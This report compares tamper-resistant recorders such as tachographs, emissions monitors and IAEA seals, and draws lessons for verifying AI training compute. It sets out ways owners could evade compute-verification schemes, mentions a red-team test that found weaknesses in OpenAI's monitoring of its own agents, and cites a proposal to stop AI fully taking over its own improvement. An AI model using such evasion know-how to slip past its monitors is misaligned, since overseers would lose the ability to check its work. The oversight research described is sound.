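Iran's fear that inspection data will reach its enemies is harder to dismiss. In November 2026 it told IAEA members that the United States, as a Board member, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that nothing guaranteed the information "would not be used for further attacks" (The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). It also cited a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Eslami called the pressure for inspections an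 attempt to assess bomb damage.

The Board has given Iran grounds for this worry. In November 2025 it asked Grossi to report the locations and quantities of Iran's enriched uranium, which someone planning an air strike would want to know. The agency's reports to members are confidential, but journalists at two news agencies saw the November 2026 report the day it went out. There is also a precedent from another inspection body. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership.

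Iran has accused Grossi of passing on sensitive information, but none of this shows that the IAEA's data guided the attacks on Iran. Israel and the United States also have satellites and spies. As partial solutions, the agency proposed examining the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, and in November 2026 it encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures", according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency could perhaps also confirm quantities to the Board without giving locations, but the Board would have to accept less than it asked for.

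Iran's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of diversion than it might seem. A state that had moved its uranium to a secret plant would keep inspectors out, but so might a state that had diverted nothing and expected more bombing. If both were equally likely to refuse, the IAEA could not infer from the refusal whether the state had diverted uranium, although the need to find out would be just as urgent.

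### Who acts on the warning

In both countries the monitoring equipment, or its removal, warned the IAEA in time for governments to respond. The agency cannot force its way into a plant or shut one down. A transport ministry can take a truck off the road if its recorder doesn't work, but the IAEA can only report a state to its Board, which can report the state to the Security Council.

That route has sometimes led to action. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the council ordered it to halt some nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it didn't. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls action unlikely because Russia and China, which both voted against, can veto council resolutions. The earlier sanctions had already returned in 2025, so the council has fewer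 new penalties to threaten.

The United States and Israel were willing and able to use force. Their attacks in 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium more than any inspection could have. The attacks also ended the inspections that had verified nearly all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, so nobody outside Iran can now measure how much of the programme survived.

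## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The recorders differ in who owns them, how operators cheat and what happens to those caught.

| Recorder | Operators | Who approves it | Who owns it | Usual point of attack | Usual means of discovery | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European tachographs | Hundreds of thousands of companies | Type-approval authorities | Truck company | How drivers use charts and cards | Distances or documents that don't match | Fines; prison in some countries |
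| American ELDs | Hundreds of thousands of carriers | The maker, after a check of its paperwork | Carrier, though suppliers often run the servers | Driver accounts and stored logs | Inspections and supporting documents | Driver off the road for ten hours; device removed from the list |
| American stack monitors | 1,135 plants in 2023 | EPA, after tests | Plant | Monitor settings | Disclosure by a company involved | Fixed price per excess ton; fines and probation for tampering |
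| Chinese stack monitors | 14,410 firms in 2013 | Local environmental bureaus | Plant | Uncertain, probably readings and gaps | Inspections and satellite data | Fines; prison since 2017 |
| Surat dust monitors | 318 plants in the market trial | Gujarat Pollution Control Board | Plant | Calibration | Independent re-measurement | Deductions from a deposit, in the market only |
| IAEA seals and cameras | 191 states | IAEA | Mostly the IAEA | Open removal or refusal of access | Immediately obvious | Report to the UN Security Council |

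Two rows rest on very few incidents: Berkshire Power for the American stack monitors, and North Korea and Iran for the IAEA.

Secret cheating usually came to light because a distance, a document or a second measurement contradicted the record, or because somebody confessed, and seldom because a seal broke or a signature failed. The recorder itself does expose some crude cheating. In Commercial Motor's *Drivers' hours falsification*, a British transport solicitor says that the most common tachograph offence is taking the card out and driving through a compulsory break. The vehicle unit still logs the movement, so anyone who compares its data with the card's will notice. Companies can make this comparison because they must download the unit's data every 90 days.

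In the comparisons below, a recorder held if its record stayed close to the truth, or if someone soon noticed that it hadn't.

### Stronger devices

The IAEA's equipment fits this explanation best. An independent body looks for weaknesses in every seal the agency authorises, and the best-known breaches, in North Korea and Iran, were open. A state that expects a secret attack to fail has more reason to cut the seal openly. But a perfect forgery would go undetected, and the agency also relies on cameras and repeated measurements, so the seals alone can't explain the pattern.

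The digital tachograph fits worst. In 2003 a British minister told Parliament that it "will address the common misuses" of the paper version (Hansard, 2003). Sherrington wrote in *Fiddler on the hoof* (2010) that digital tachographs appeared as prone to cheating as the paper ones. In June 2010 an industry representative told the trade magazine Commercial Motor that nobody had predicted how easily "a simple magnet" could corrupt them, though the head of a hauliers' association said British drivers rarely used one. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they agree with what enforcement officers told Anderson.

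A tachograph that nobody could tamper with would have prevented at most about 330, or 31 per cent, of the 1,060 offences in the British survey of convictions, because about 727 were for procedural fraud. The benefit could be larger if much of the tampering escaped the survey, and smaller if some offenders had switched methods. For example, armoured cables reduced one attack, in which drivers short-circuited the sensor's signal, but Anderson found that blown fuses still provided a plausible excuse. Strengthening one part of a recorder helps most when the remaining attacks are harder to carry out or easier to detect.

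### A cross-check outside the operator's control

The European truck cases best support this explanation. British inspectors detected most tampering because the recorded distances were impossible, and French gendarmes caught a lorry the same way in 2026. The Berkshire case also fits, since the plant falsified its NOx emissions, which nobody could calculate from its fuel records. But its permit limited NOx, so the plant would have had a reason to falsify that figure anyway.

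The Chinese power plants fit the pattern worst. A NASA satellite was already collecting data when plants in the key regions reported a large fall in SO2 that the satellite didn't detect. If those plants falsified their readings, the satellite data didn't deter them. In 2018 Karplus and colleagues were still proposing that policymakers use such comparisons to find major cases of manipulation. Operators have little reason to fear a second measurement that the verifier doesn't use.

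The satellite comparison was also possible for only the 16 per cent of plants in the researchers' data that were isolated enough. A cross-check against documents can fail because the documents are falsified too, as when American ELD suppliers altered shipping documents to match the false logs.

Cross-checks therefore explain how frauds came to light better than they explain why some operators stayed honest.

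### A checker the operator neither chooses nor pays

The best evidence for any of the five explanations comes from the audit reform in Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29 per cent of audits under the old system falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

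Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them. So the reform didn't simply attract more honest auditors. It changed their incentives, through fees and supervision as well as independence.

Iran fits the pattern worst, because IAEA inspectors don't depend on Iran for their business, but this didn't help once Iran closed its plants to them. Independence gives checkers a reason to report honestly what they see, but it doesn't give them access or stop an operator from preparing for their visit, as the one at Berkshire Power did.

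### Automatic penalties for missing data

The dust market in Surat supports this explanation best. Greenstone and colleagues set out the rule for filling gaps in a plant's readings:

| Share of the week's data received | Emissions rate charged for the missing time |
|---|---|
| Over 95% | The plant's average for the week |
| 80–95% | Its 75th percentile for the week |
| 50–80% | Its 90th percentile for the week |
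| 1–50% | Its 90th percentile for the previous three months |
| Under 1% | A flat 8.08 kg an hour |

The flat rate was more than twice the average that testers had measured before the trial, about 3.6 kg an hour. If the board applied it to all 168 hours of a week, the plant would need permits for 1,357 kg. The cap eventually allowed an average of 1,049 kg per plant for a whole month.

Six of the 162 plants in the market never sent a day's readings, compared with 20 of the 156 plants outside it. Closures don't explain the gap, because similar numbers of plants closed in each group. But the plants outside the market later largely caught up without facing the penalty. The penalty therefore probably made plants start reporting sooner, but how much it mattered after that is less clear.

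American power plants look like another success, since they measured 99.4 per cent of their hourly data from 2015 to 2019 and used substitute values for the rest, according to EPA (2021). Substitute values can overstate emissions, which penalises plants for missing data. For SO2 this penalty was small because allowances had become so cheap, although other trading programmes use the same monitors. About 42 per cent of the substitute values came from the formulas most likely to overstate emissions, which apply to long or repeated failures, so the penalty didn't prevent all of these. The IAEA's equipment was available more than 99.9 per cent of the time without any such penalty, which suggests that good maintenance can achieve much the same result.

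Berkshire Power fits worst, because its fraud depended on false readings and not on missing ones.

### Frequent inspection

British trucking provides the best support for frequent inspection, but the evidence is weak. In 1998 Anderson reported that Britain, which enforced the rules tightly, had proportionally fewer fatal accidents involving heavy vehicles than any other EU country, although its drivers worked longer weeks on average. Countries also differ in roads and traffic, and a low accident rate doesn't show that the tachograph records had not been falsified.

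The inspection experiment in Gujarat fits worst. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the extra visits improved compliance only slightly, and suggests that they were poorly targeted because they had to be random. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest.

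Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of how inspections affect pollution. In its simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The exact ratio depends on the model, but the regulator's choices seem to have been useful even though the researchers found that it knew little about how much each plant polluted. Better monitoring could help it choose which plants to inspect.

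Continuous monitoring is close to the most frequent inspection possible, but in Surat the monitors alone had no detectable effect. Besides running the trial described earlier, Greenstone and colleagues compared the regulator's manual samples from 197 plants. Installing a monitor changed the dust concentration by an estimated 0.4 milligrams per cubic metre, compared with an average of 143. The margin of error was about 47 in either direction, so this test alone can't rule out a fall of nearly a third.

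### Who cheats and who is punished

Drivers accounted for 854 of the 1,060 convictions (81 per cent) in the British tachograph survey, but companies were often involved too. Ghosting with swapped trucks usually needed the company's cooperation, and at least one company had wired all its vehicles so that the sensor's pulses could be interrupted on demand.

Drivers are easier to convict than companies, because police can catch them at the wheel with a false chart. Hansard records that courts convicted companies for "causing or permitting" an offence, so a prosecutor needed evidence linking the company to the driver's offence. Counting convictions also exaggerates the drivers' share of responsibility. If a company ordered ten drivers to cheat and a court convicted all ten and the company, drivers would make up 91 per cent of the convictions, although the company made the decision.

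Anderson reports that self-employed drivers, who had no employer to give them orders, broke the rules even more than employed drivers did, so employers' orders may not explain most of the violations.

The division of blame affects deterrence. Cheating is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, but this assumes that the same party receives both. If the company keeps the gain and only the driver risks a fine, the company's expected penalty is zero, so any gain makes cheating worthwhile for the company. The driver may refuse or demand more pay, but a driver who could be fired for refusing has little bargaining power. The American order that takes a driver off the road for ten hours is better designed in this respect because it also delays the company's load.

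At Berkshire Power, the companies bore most of the cost. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Sentenced for Tampering*, lists these payments:

| | Criminal fine | Community payment |
|---|---|---|
| Plant owner | $2.75 million | $750,000 |
| Management company | $500,000 | $250,000 |

The two companies also agreed to pay the federal energy regulator about $3 million for misrepresenting when the plant was available. These penalties fell on the businesses that would have lost revenue if the plant had reduced its output or shut down for repairs.

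According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the technician and the operations manager, who both received probation, had followed orders that came from the general manager. Punishing only the technician would not have removed the motive for the fraud. It could also discourage disclosure, because the people who adjust a monitor are often best able to report the fraud. But giving those people complete immunity would make it easier for managers to recruit someone to do the tampering.

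### What the number of known frauds can't show

The number of convictions depends on how many frauds operators commit, how many of those frauds inspectors examine, and how many they recognise and prove, so a change in the number could come from any of the three. British courts convicted 1,701 lorry drivers of hours offences in 2000–01, 1,507 in 2001–02 and 1,568 in 2002–03, according to Hansard. The government began paying for more roadside examiners in 2001–02. Convictions may have fallen because drivers became more honest, or because the new examiners spent their time on brakes and overloaded lorries.

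Conviction figures are especially likely to undercount new methods of cheating. Anderson reports that enforcement officers took time to identify each new method, so convictions for it would start low even if it was common. Magistrates' courts also lacked a central system for reporting convictions, which helped repeat offenders avoid heavier penalties.

A verifier can better estimate how common tampering is by thoroughly examining a random sample. If inspectors took apart the recording equipment on 400 randomly chosen trucks and found tampering on 40, they could estimate the rate at 10 per cent, give or take about three percentage points. They would still miss any method they couldn't recognise. Targeted inspections catch more offenders for the same effort, but they can't show how common cheating is among operators nobody suspects, so a verifier needs both kinds of inspection.

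The cases aren't a random sample of recorders. Some are well documented because the fraud became a scandal, and others because an authority published data or let researchers in. Karplus and colleagues, for example, studied the four Chinese provinces that supplied monitor readings from November 2013. Recorders that work properly attract little attention, as do those that operators falsify without being caught, so the known cases could make recorders look either better or worse than they are.

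Only a few of the studies have a control group. The four randomised trials (of audits, inspections, monitors and the dust market) all took place in Gujarat, with the same regulator and largely the same researchers. They are good evidence about factories there but may not apply to a trucking company or a state with a nuclear programme. None of the trials isolated the effect of a stronger device or an outside cross-check, so the evidence for those two explanations comes from case histories and less controlled comparisons.

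Even a randomised trial depends on the recorder that measures its result. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the Surat market cut emissions by about 25 per cent, assuming each plant emitted at its average rate while its data were missing. If the market plants instead emitted at their 90th percentile during the gaps, while the other plants emitted at their average, the estimated reduction falls to about 10 per cent, which could be due to chance. This assumption is pessimistic, because the market charged plants at high rates for long gaps, which left them less to gain from hiding their dirtiest hours.

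## Recorders proposed for AI training clusters

Researchers have designed several recorders for the computers that train AI models. In these designs the operator is the compute owner, the organisation that owns the chips and data centres. The verifier could be a regulator, a foreign government or an international agency. Many of the ideas come from IAEA inspections. The designers generally assume that the owner would break the rules if nobody could tell.

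### Training runs and how to measure them

An AI model is largely a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets the weights over thousands or millions of steps. In each step, computers feed the model a batch of data, measure how far its answers fall short of an objective, and adjust the weights slightly. This runs on AI chips, processors built to do vast numbers of multiplications at once. A cluster is a group of these chips, often many thousands, joined by fast cables so that they can train one model together.

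The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the speed of NVIDIA's H100 chip at about 10^15 FLOP a second, or 8.6 × 10^19 a day. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which would take one H100 3,640 days at that speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 about 116,000 days, so a cluster of 10,000 could finish it in 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40 per cent of that speed.

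Only large organisations can assemble enough chips for a large training run, so these runs are hard to hide. But the same hardware can produce a useful model or a criminal's tool, and an inspector who walks through the data centre can't tell which without a record of what the chips did.

### What each rule requires a recorder to show

| Question | Example of a rule | What the recorder must show |
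|---|---|---|
| How much compute did the run use? | No run above 10^25 FLOP without approval | The operations done by every chip that worked on the run |
| Which run used it? | Developers must declare all large runs | That the declared runs account for the chips' time |
| What data and objectives went in? | No training on code that exploits software flaws | The data, the settings and the order of the steps |
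| Which tests did the model pass? | Safety tests before release | That the results are genuine and belong to this model |

Some proposals mainly limit compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training. They make verification a key part of it because the parties don't trust each other.

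Enforcing even a limit on compute takes more than a meter on each chip, because the meter wouldn't show which model the operations were used to train. An owner could report a prohibited run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP as four runs of 10^25, each starting from the previous run's final weights. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that a known formula generates from a short number. Inspectors can regenerate those weights to check that a run reported as new isn't a continuation of an earlier one.

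Rules on data and objectives need a far more detailed record. One such rule might limit how much of a run uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, Cankaya argues that total FLOP reveals little about compliance with these rules and wants evidence that can identify every individual calculation. A record that detailed would contain many trade secrets, so the main designs try to let the verifier check it without reading it.

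A perfect record also can't show that the rule is a good one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that someone still has to establish whether a limit on operations or a test score addresses the danger it is meant to address.

### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit's design uses the weights as evidence of how the owner trained the model. The weights at any moment are the nearly exact result of the starting point, the data and the settings, so it should be very hard to invent a different run that would have produced them. The checks work as follows:

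1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work and copies the weights in the chip's memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only part of it.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint like the one in a digital signature. It stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The owner keeps the copy itself.
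3. The owner also keeps a transcript of every run, with the settings, the data in order and the full weights at regular intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can visit the data centre, or the owner can send the chips to a neutral site.
5. The owner loads the transcript onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Software there repeats a few segments of the training.

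Suppose that the owner saved the weights W₁ and, some steps later, W₂. The software starts from W₁, trains on the recorded data for the same number of steps and obtains W₂′. It accepts the segment if

distance between W₂ and W₂′ < ε,

where ε is a small allowance, needed because two repetitions of the same training drift slightly apart. If the transcript has 1,000 equal segments, repeating ten of them costs 1 per cent of the original compute. The software can then search the data or test the finished model, and report only whether the run kept the rules.

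The chip holds its own private key, but the chipmaker holds the key that signs the firmware. The chip runs only firmware signed with the chipmaker's key, so the verifier has to trust the chipmaker. Current attestation is weak against an owner with physical access to the chips, which is why Shavit proposes that inspectors examine a sample of them in person.

The sample can be fairly small. Suppose that an owner of 100,000 H100s secretly uses about 314 of them for a year on a run of roughly 10^25 FLOP. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of taking at least one in any 30-day period. A chip picked at random therefore holds evidence with a probability p of about 0.00314 × 0.95, or 0.003. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence, the verifier needs

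1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.9,

which gives about 770 inspections a year. The number rises in proportion to the number of chips and their speed. For ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector that would take 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

These figures apply to a run of at least twice the permitted size. Snapshots from before the run crossed the limit don't prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped there. The verifier also needs a complete list of chips, because it can't select chips it doesn't know about. Shavit proposes a directory that follows each chip from the factory to its owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips.

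Repeating the training is the least secure step. Researchers have published ways to fool earlier versions of the check, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem. If the chip logged a hash of the training data before the run began, the owner couldn't later choose data to fit the snapshots. But in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its data during the run, so there is no complete dataset to hash beforehand.

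### A sealed processor beside each chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a second, much smaller computer, called a guarantee processor, to each AI chip. A sealed enclosure would protect both. The guarantee processor's makers could publish its design so that outsiders could look for back doors, whereas makers of AI chips generally keep their designs secret.

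In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. Before a run, the owner declares which chips will work together. Each guarantee processor then creates a temporary key and sends it only to the declared partners, which need it to read the chip's output. An undeclared chip can't join the run, so the declaration fixes the size of the cluster. During the run, the guarantee processors check whether the work follows the agreed rule. If it does, they sign a certificate that the owner can show to the verifier without revealing the model.

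The key that signs the certificates stays inside the enclosure, and somebody must publish the matching public keys, as chip manufacturers usually do today. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors the factory publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them. After installation, the processor accepts a change to the rules only if enough members of an agreed group have approved it. If the group consisted of five governments and four had to approve, no single government could loosen a limit or add a surveillance function.

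A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to protect a record of past work if somebody inspects it. To enforce a promise about future work, the enclosure would also have to permanently disable the AI chip when anyone opened it, because otherwise the owner could openly break the seal and keep using the chip. The device would then control whether the chip can run, as well as record what it does.

The enclosure is hard to engineer. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape without leaving an opening for tampering. Sealing a whole rack is simpler than sealing each chip, but opening the rack for a repair then breaks the seal. If a rack holds 72 chips and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year (an invented rate), the chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.95^72, or about 97 per cent. Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spare chips.

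They guess that owners would normally accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent, or 5 per cent if a regulation required it. Encryption alone could use up much of that. They roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fastest links to other chips would take about 3 per cent of its computing power.

Timing is another difficulty. The report's goal is large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. But it estimates that if a manufacturer built the device into its chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development. Even if the manufacturer had started when the report appeared in April 2025, that would not happen until some time between the end of 2028 and early 2033. An add-on device, such as a replacement network card, would be quicker to install but easier for an owner to separate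 from the chip.

### Network taps and repeated calculations

In a working paper, Cankaya assumes that rival governments can't agree to trust the same complex chip, and so proposes putting the recorder on the cables outside. The owner arranges the AI chips in units whose only outside connections are monitored optical cables. On each cable, a glass splitter copies the light to a network tap, a simple device with no software. The tap hashes all the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. A second splitter gives the owner a copy of the tap's output, so the owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets.

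The owner stores the traffic and lists what each part of it was. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a closed room on its own site. The room contains at least three computer systems, including one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each system checks that the data match the hashes, repeats the original calculation and applies the rule. The result leaves the room only if all the systems agree.

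An owner that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check outright, but if the repeated calculation gives a different answer, either the owner's account was false or something malfunctioned. A broken IAEA seal is ambiguous in the same way. Cankaya says the two sides must agree in advance how to investigate, but leaves the procedure to others.

The taps sign their hashes, but the design doesn't depend on the signing keys alone. Several processors from different suppliers compute each hash, and guards, cameras and random inspections protect the cables. The parts that both sides must be able to inspect fully are all simple. The splitters, for example, are essentially fused strands of glass.

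This arrangement suits inference (running a finished model) better than training. An inference unit can be as small as a few hundred chips, with modest traffic crossing its boundary. During training, chips throughout the cluster exchange huge quantities of data about the weights, so either the boundary would have to surround the whole cluster or the taps would have to sample much faster internal cables. Cankaya lists the second option as an open engineering question.

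The number of checks needed also depends on the kind of rule. About 3,000 random checks would probably expose an owner who falsified one record in a thousand. But 100,000 H100s at full speed do about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, and a thousandth of that is ten times what training GPT-3 took. The same number of checks could therefore miss larger hidden runs as clusters grew.

### Six layers of verification

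Baker and colleagues combine these approaches with others that need no new technology. They propose six layers and argue that each, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs and signed statements from the chip | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
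| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Needs accurate estimates of how efficiently a cluster works |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Depends on whether people can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Hard for other countries to verify |

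In the sensor layer, power meters indicate how much work a cluster could have done, and the verifier compares this with the work in the declared runs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cluster could do 10 × 10^25 FLOP in three months at 100 per cent efficiency. The owner declares runs totalling 3 × 10^25 FLOP and says that its software achieved 30 per cent efficiency, so the runs took the full three months. If the software had really achieved 40 per cent, the same runs would have needed only three quarters of that time, leaving enough for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues therefore say that researchers still need better estimates of efficiency and of the power that a given run should draw.

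The technical layers among the six are not fully independent. Both the taps and the sensors are likely to need a small trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a flaw in that cluster could undermine both. The three layers that rely on people don't have this weakness. Governments could also set them up with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

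No device can record work in a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. To find such centres, the scheme relies on satellite images, financial audits, intelligence and the tracking of chips from the factory onward. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that owners will probably be able to get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

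### What exists in late 2026

Many of the parts are on sale, but nobody appears to have assembled them into a working recorder for training rules.

| Component | Most advanced public version |
|---|---|
| Attestation on AI chips | On sale, mainly to protect customers' data |
| Ordinary network taps and power meters | On sale |
| Guarantee processor | Prototype that measures power use |
| Exact repetition of a model's calculations | Proof of concept for inference on a small model |
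| Tap that two hostile parties could both rely on | Published design |
| Room for repeating calculations under mutual distrust | Published design, with earlier examples from nuclear arms control |
| Full guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Published design |
| Weight snapshots with secure re-running of training | Published design with unsolved problems |

The chip features are the closest to use. NVIDIA's H100 offers confidential computing, which isolates a customer's work in a protected environment and attests to the software loaded there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most relevant existing base for checking AI developers, but says it needs more research and development before a regulator could rely on it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that most hardware does not yet have full governance functions built into the chip.

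The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already using such features in 2025 to develop credible records of how a developer trained a model. These records can support an honest developer's account of a declared run, but they can't show that the developer made no other runs, because nothing obliges it to use the recording software every time.

Cloud companies sell similar protection. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google rents out confidential machines with attestation, and Amazon offers isolated environments on ordinary processors. Neither extends this protection to the service through which most customers send requests to a model. This finding concerns inference rather than training, but it suggests that companies can sell a feature for some time before anyone applies it to the most important models.

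Network taps have a longer track record. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its traffic under European financial rules. An exchange can choose a supplier it trusts, but a treaty would need a tap that neither side could secretly alter. Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic at full speed without software.

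Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the closed room. They prove mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing anything about the confidential inputs. In one demonstration, an NVIDIA A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) through a model with 13 billion weights. The same chip could do the calculation in under a second. Training would be a much larger task, but Cankaya thinks such proofs may already be practical for small random samples of inference.

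### What the law can require

No law appears to require a recorder on training hardware yet. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the model's developer must notify the European Commission. But the developer calculates the training compute from its own records.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These powers cover examination and sanction, two of the later steps from event to punishment, but they don't create an independent record while the chips are running.

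American rules rely mainly on published documents and promises. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

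Companies also monitor their own systems. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. The test exposed new vulnerabilities but did not assess changes OpenAI was already making.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the development of the most advanced models. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. An evaluator with an employee's access could question engineers and might hear about an undeclared training run,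 but would still need the company's own logs to establish what a cluster did on a particular night.

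## What the cases predict for organisations that own AI compute

No owner of AI chips appears to have been required to run a recorder that checks its training, so the earlier cases can support only predictions. Some of the arguments below come from published research, and the rest are inferences from what truck companies, power plants and nuclear states did. Each prediction comes with a result that would count against it.

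### How much a 1 per cent error can hide

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the work that a group of chips has done:

Compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If the accounts are wrong by 1 per cent, 1,000 chips could be doing undeclared work. In a year, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, they would perform

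1,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than the EU's notification threshold of 10^25, which was still in the law on 27 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The Commission can amend the threshold, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the same error would hide only an eighth of a notifiable run.

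The next table shows how much work the 100,000 chips could hide in a year.

| Useful operations per chip per second | 0.1% error | 1% error | 5% error | Error that hides 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 0.8% |
| 1.2 × 10^15 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 0.26% |
| 4 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 0.08% |

Faster chips therefore need more accurate meters, unless the threshold rises with them.

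Inspectors can count chips exactly, unlike plutonium dissolved in acid. Most of the error would come from estimating how heavily the owner had used the chips. An owner that declared 40 per cent utilisation and achieved 40.4 would hide the same 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, even with every chip in its recorded location.

### Cheating will move to what the recorder does not see

If governments require recorders on all declared clusters, most of the violations discovered in the first five years will involve undeclared chips, mislabelled runs or false inputs. This prediction is wrong if most involve opened casings, stolen keys or altered logs.

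Baker and colleagues argue that a violator will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection, so a verification scheme is only about as good as its weakest part. The tachograph cases seem to support this. Most of the British convictions were for procedural fraud, and encrypting the sensor cable led cheats to buy gearbox simulators.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that part to be the search for undeclared chips. They measure sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The table adds the time each site would need to reach 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed above.

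| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | What an outside observer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | A site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 29 days | A 10-megawatt load and unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 289 days | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 8 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One satellite image classifier recognised all the data centres above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. A secret site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could therefore use enough compute to exceed the EU threshold within a year without looking unusual from above. Intelligence agencies may do better than this public research, but owners may also hide sites deliberately. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

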